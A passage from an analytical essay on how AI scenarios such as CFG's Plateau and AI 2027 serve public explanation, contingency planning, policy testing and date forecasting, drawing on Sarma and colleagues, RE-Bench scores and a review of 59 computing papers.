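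AI's share of the work is easy to confuse with the speed-up it produces. In the simplest model, AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, so the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Research goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, and three times as fast if it does two thirds. A ministry using Sarma and colleagues' trigger would have to reconsider its plans at a point where CFG would still answer "no".

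The real relation could be looser still. AI might run many experiments that people would never have attempted, which would raise the speed-up. Or the easy discoveries might run out, and then, as Sarma and colleagues warn, more automation might only keep progress at its present pace. A scenario in which AI does "much" of the research leaves open both how much it does and whether that changes the pace of progress.

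CFG charts the same development with RE-Bench, a METR test of seven research tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution the AI starts from, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG estimates a score for each year of each scenario, which lets readers compare the scenarios, the chart's stated purpose. But CFG gives no score at which research becomes three times as fast, so a score of 1.2 doesn't show that this threshold is near.

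### Explaining AI to the public

Computing researchers mostly use scenarios to find out what people think. Barnett and colleagues screened 555 records from a large computing library to arrive at the 59 papers mentioned earlier, and sorted them by main purpose:

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own futures with technology | 12 |
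| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats | 10 |
| Explore how people see new devices and their effects | 5 |

None of the five purposes is to estimate when something will happen, although the search terms included "predictive forecast". The review covers only one library and leaves out futures studies journals, so it can't show how other fields use scenarios.

For these purposes, a scenario can leave out the year but needs other details. In one paper, a participant complained of existing AI ethics tools, "My clients hate how abstract they are," and welcomed a scenario exercise because it was specific. In another study, tenants in social housing adapted the researchers' story about smart devices to their own homes. The story had to describe a recognisable home and let them change what happened in it. Participants usually have less freedom. In 21 of the 59 papers, they mainly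 ranked or commented on what they were given, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Participants had full control in only five papers.

The public may take a specific story for a prediction. Sarma and colleagues somewhat encourage this when they write that science fiction has "demonstrated predictive value", with cyberspace and social media as examples. Such examples leave out the predictions that failed. If 1,000 novels each describe ten inventions and one in a hundred comes true, a critic can collect 100 successes from a literature that is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Novelists also choose futures for their drama. Fiction can still suggest possibilities that nobody would find by extending a trend, and someone else can then judge how likely they are. This is a reason to read fiction for ideas, but it doesn't make a story's date or ending evidence of what will happen,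 and an author who writes for the public should say so inside the story, where people will see it.

### Preparing for a contingency

For a planner, knowing how much time will pass between a warning and its consequences matters more than knowing the year. In 2024 exercises cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

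In "Decentralised mayhem", one of Plateau's endings, a company trains a much more reliable AI agent in mid-2027. Four months after it unveils the agent, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. By December outsiders have removed the safeguards, and criminals start using the model. If the science ministry needs 18 months to hire and train inspectors, it can't wait for the breakthrough before it starts, whether the breakthrough comes in 2027 or 2031.

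The intervals and order of events in a scenario can therefore remain useful even if its dates turn out to be wrong. They are just as invented as the dates, though, so the ministry should repeat the exercise with the interval halved and doubled. If the ministry would be too late in every version, it has a good reason to start hiring without first agreeing on when AGI will come.

### Testing a policy

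A policy test needs more detail about people than about technology. The law in the ministry's question cluster, for example, would make AI companies report accidents to a regulator within 72 hours. In "Decentralised mayhem", neither the group that removes the safeguards nor the criminals are AI companies, so the law might produce no report unless it covers modified copies of a company's model. "Governments struggle to keep up" would not have revealed that gap, because it doesn't describe who does what.

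In Plateau's other ending, "A bright winter", the big training run disappoints and major harms are rare. The law would do little there, but companies would still have to comply with it. The ministry can use the two endings to see what to redraft and what the law might cost if major harms are rare, but not to judge whether it is worth passing, because CFG didn't say how likely either ending is.

### Estimating dates

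A story adds least for predicting when AI will reach a given level, because the plot makes its dates hard to change, as it did with AI 2027. Numerical forecasts are easier to revise, but their record is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. They rate specific dates as a weak signal, and trends in computing power and investment as much stronger ones.

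Forecasters should still give dates when they have them, with a definition, a range and the day they made the estimate. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI to about 2030, and by April 2026 he had brought forward his forecast for AI that fully automates coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from his group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title doesn't include a probability, but an author who had rewritten a whole story after each revision would have moved its events back several years and then forward again.
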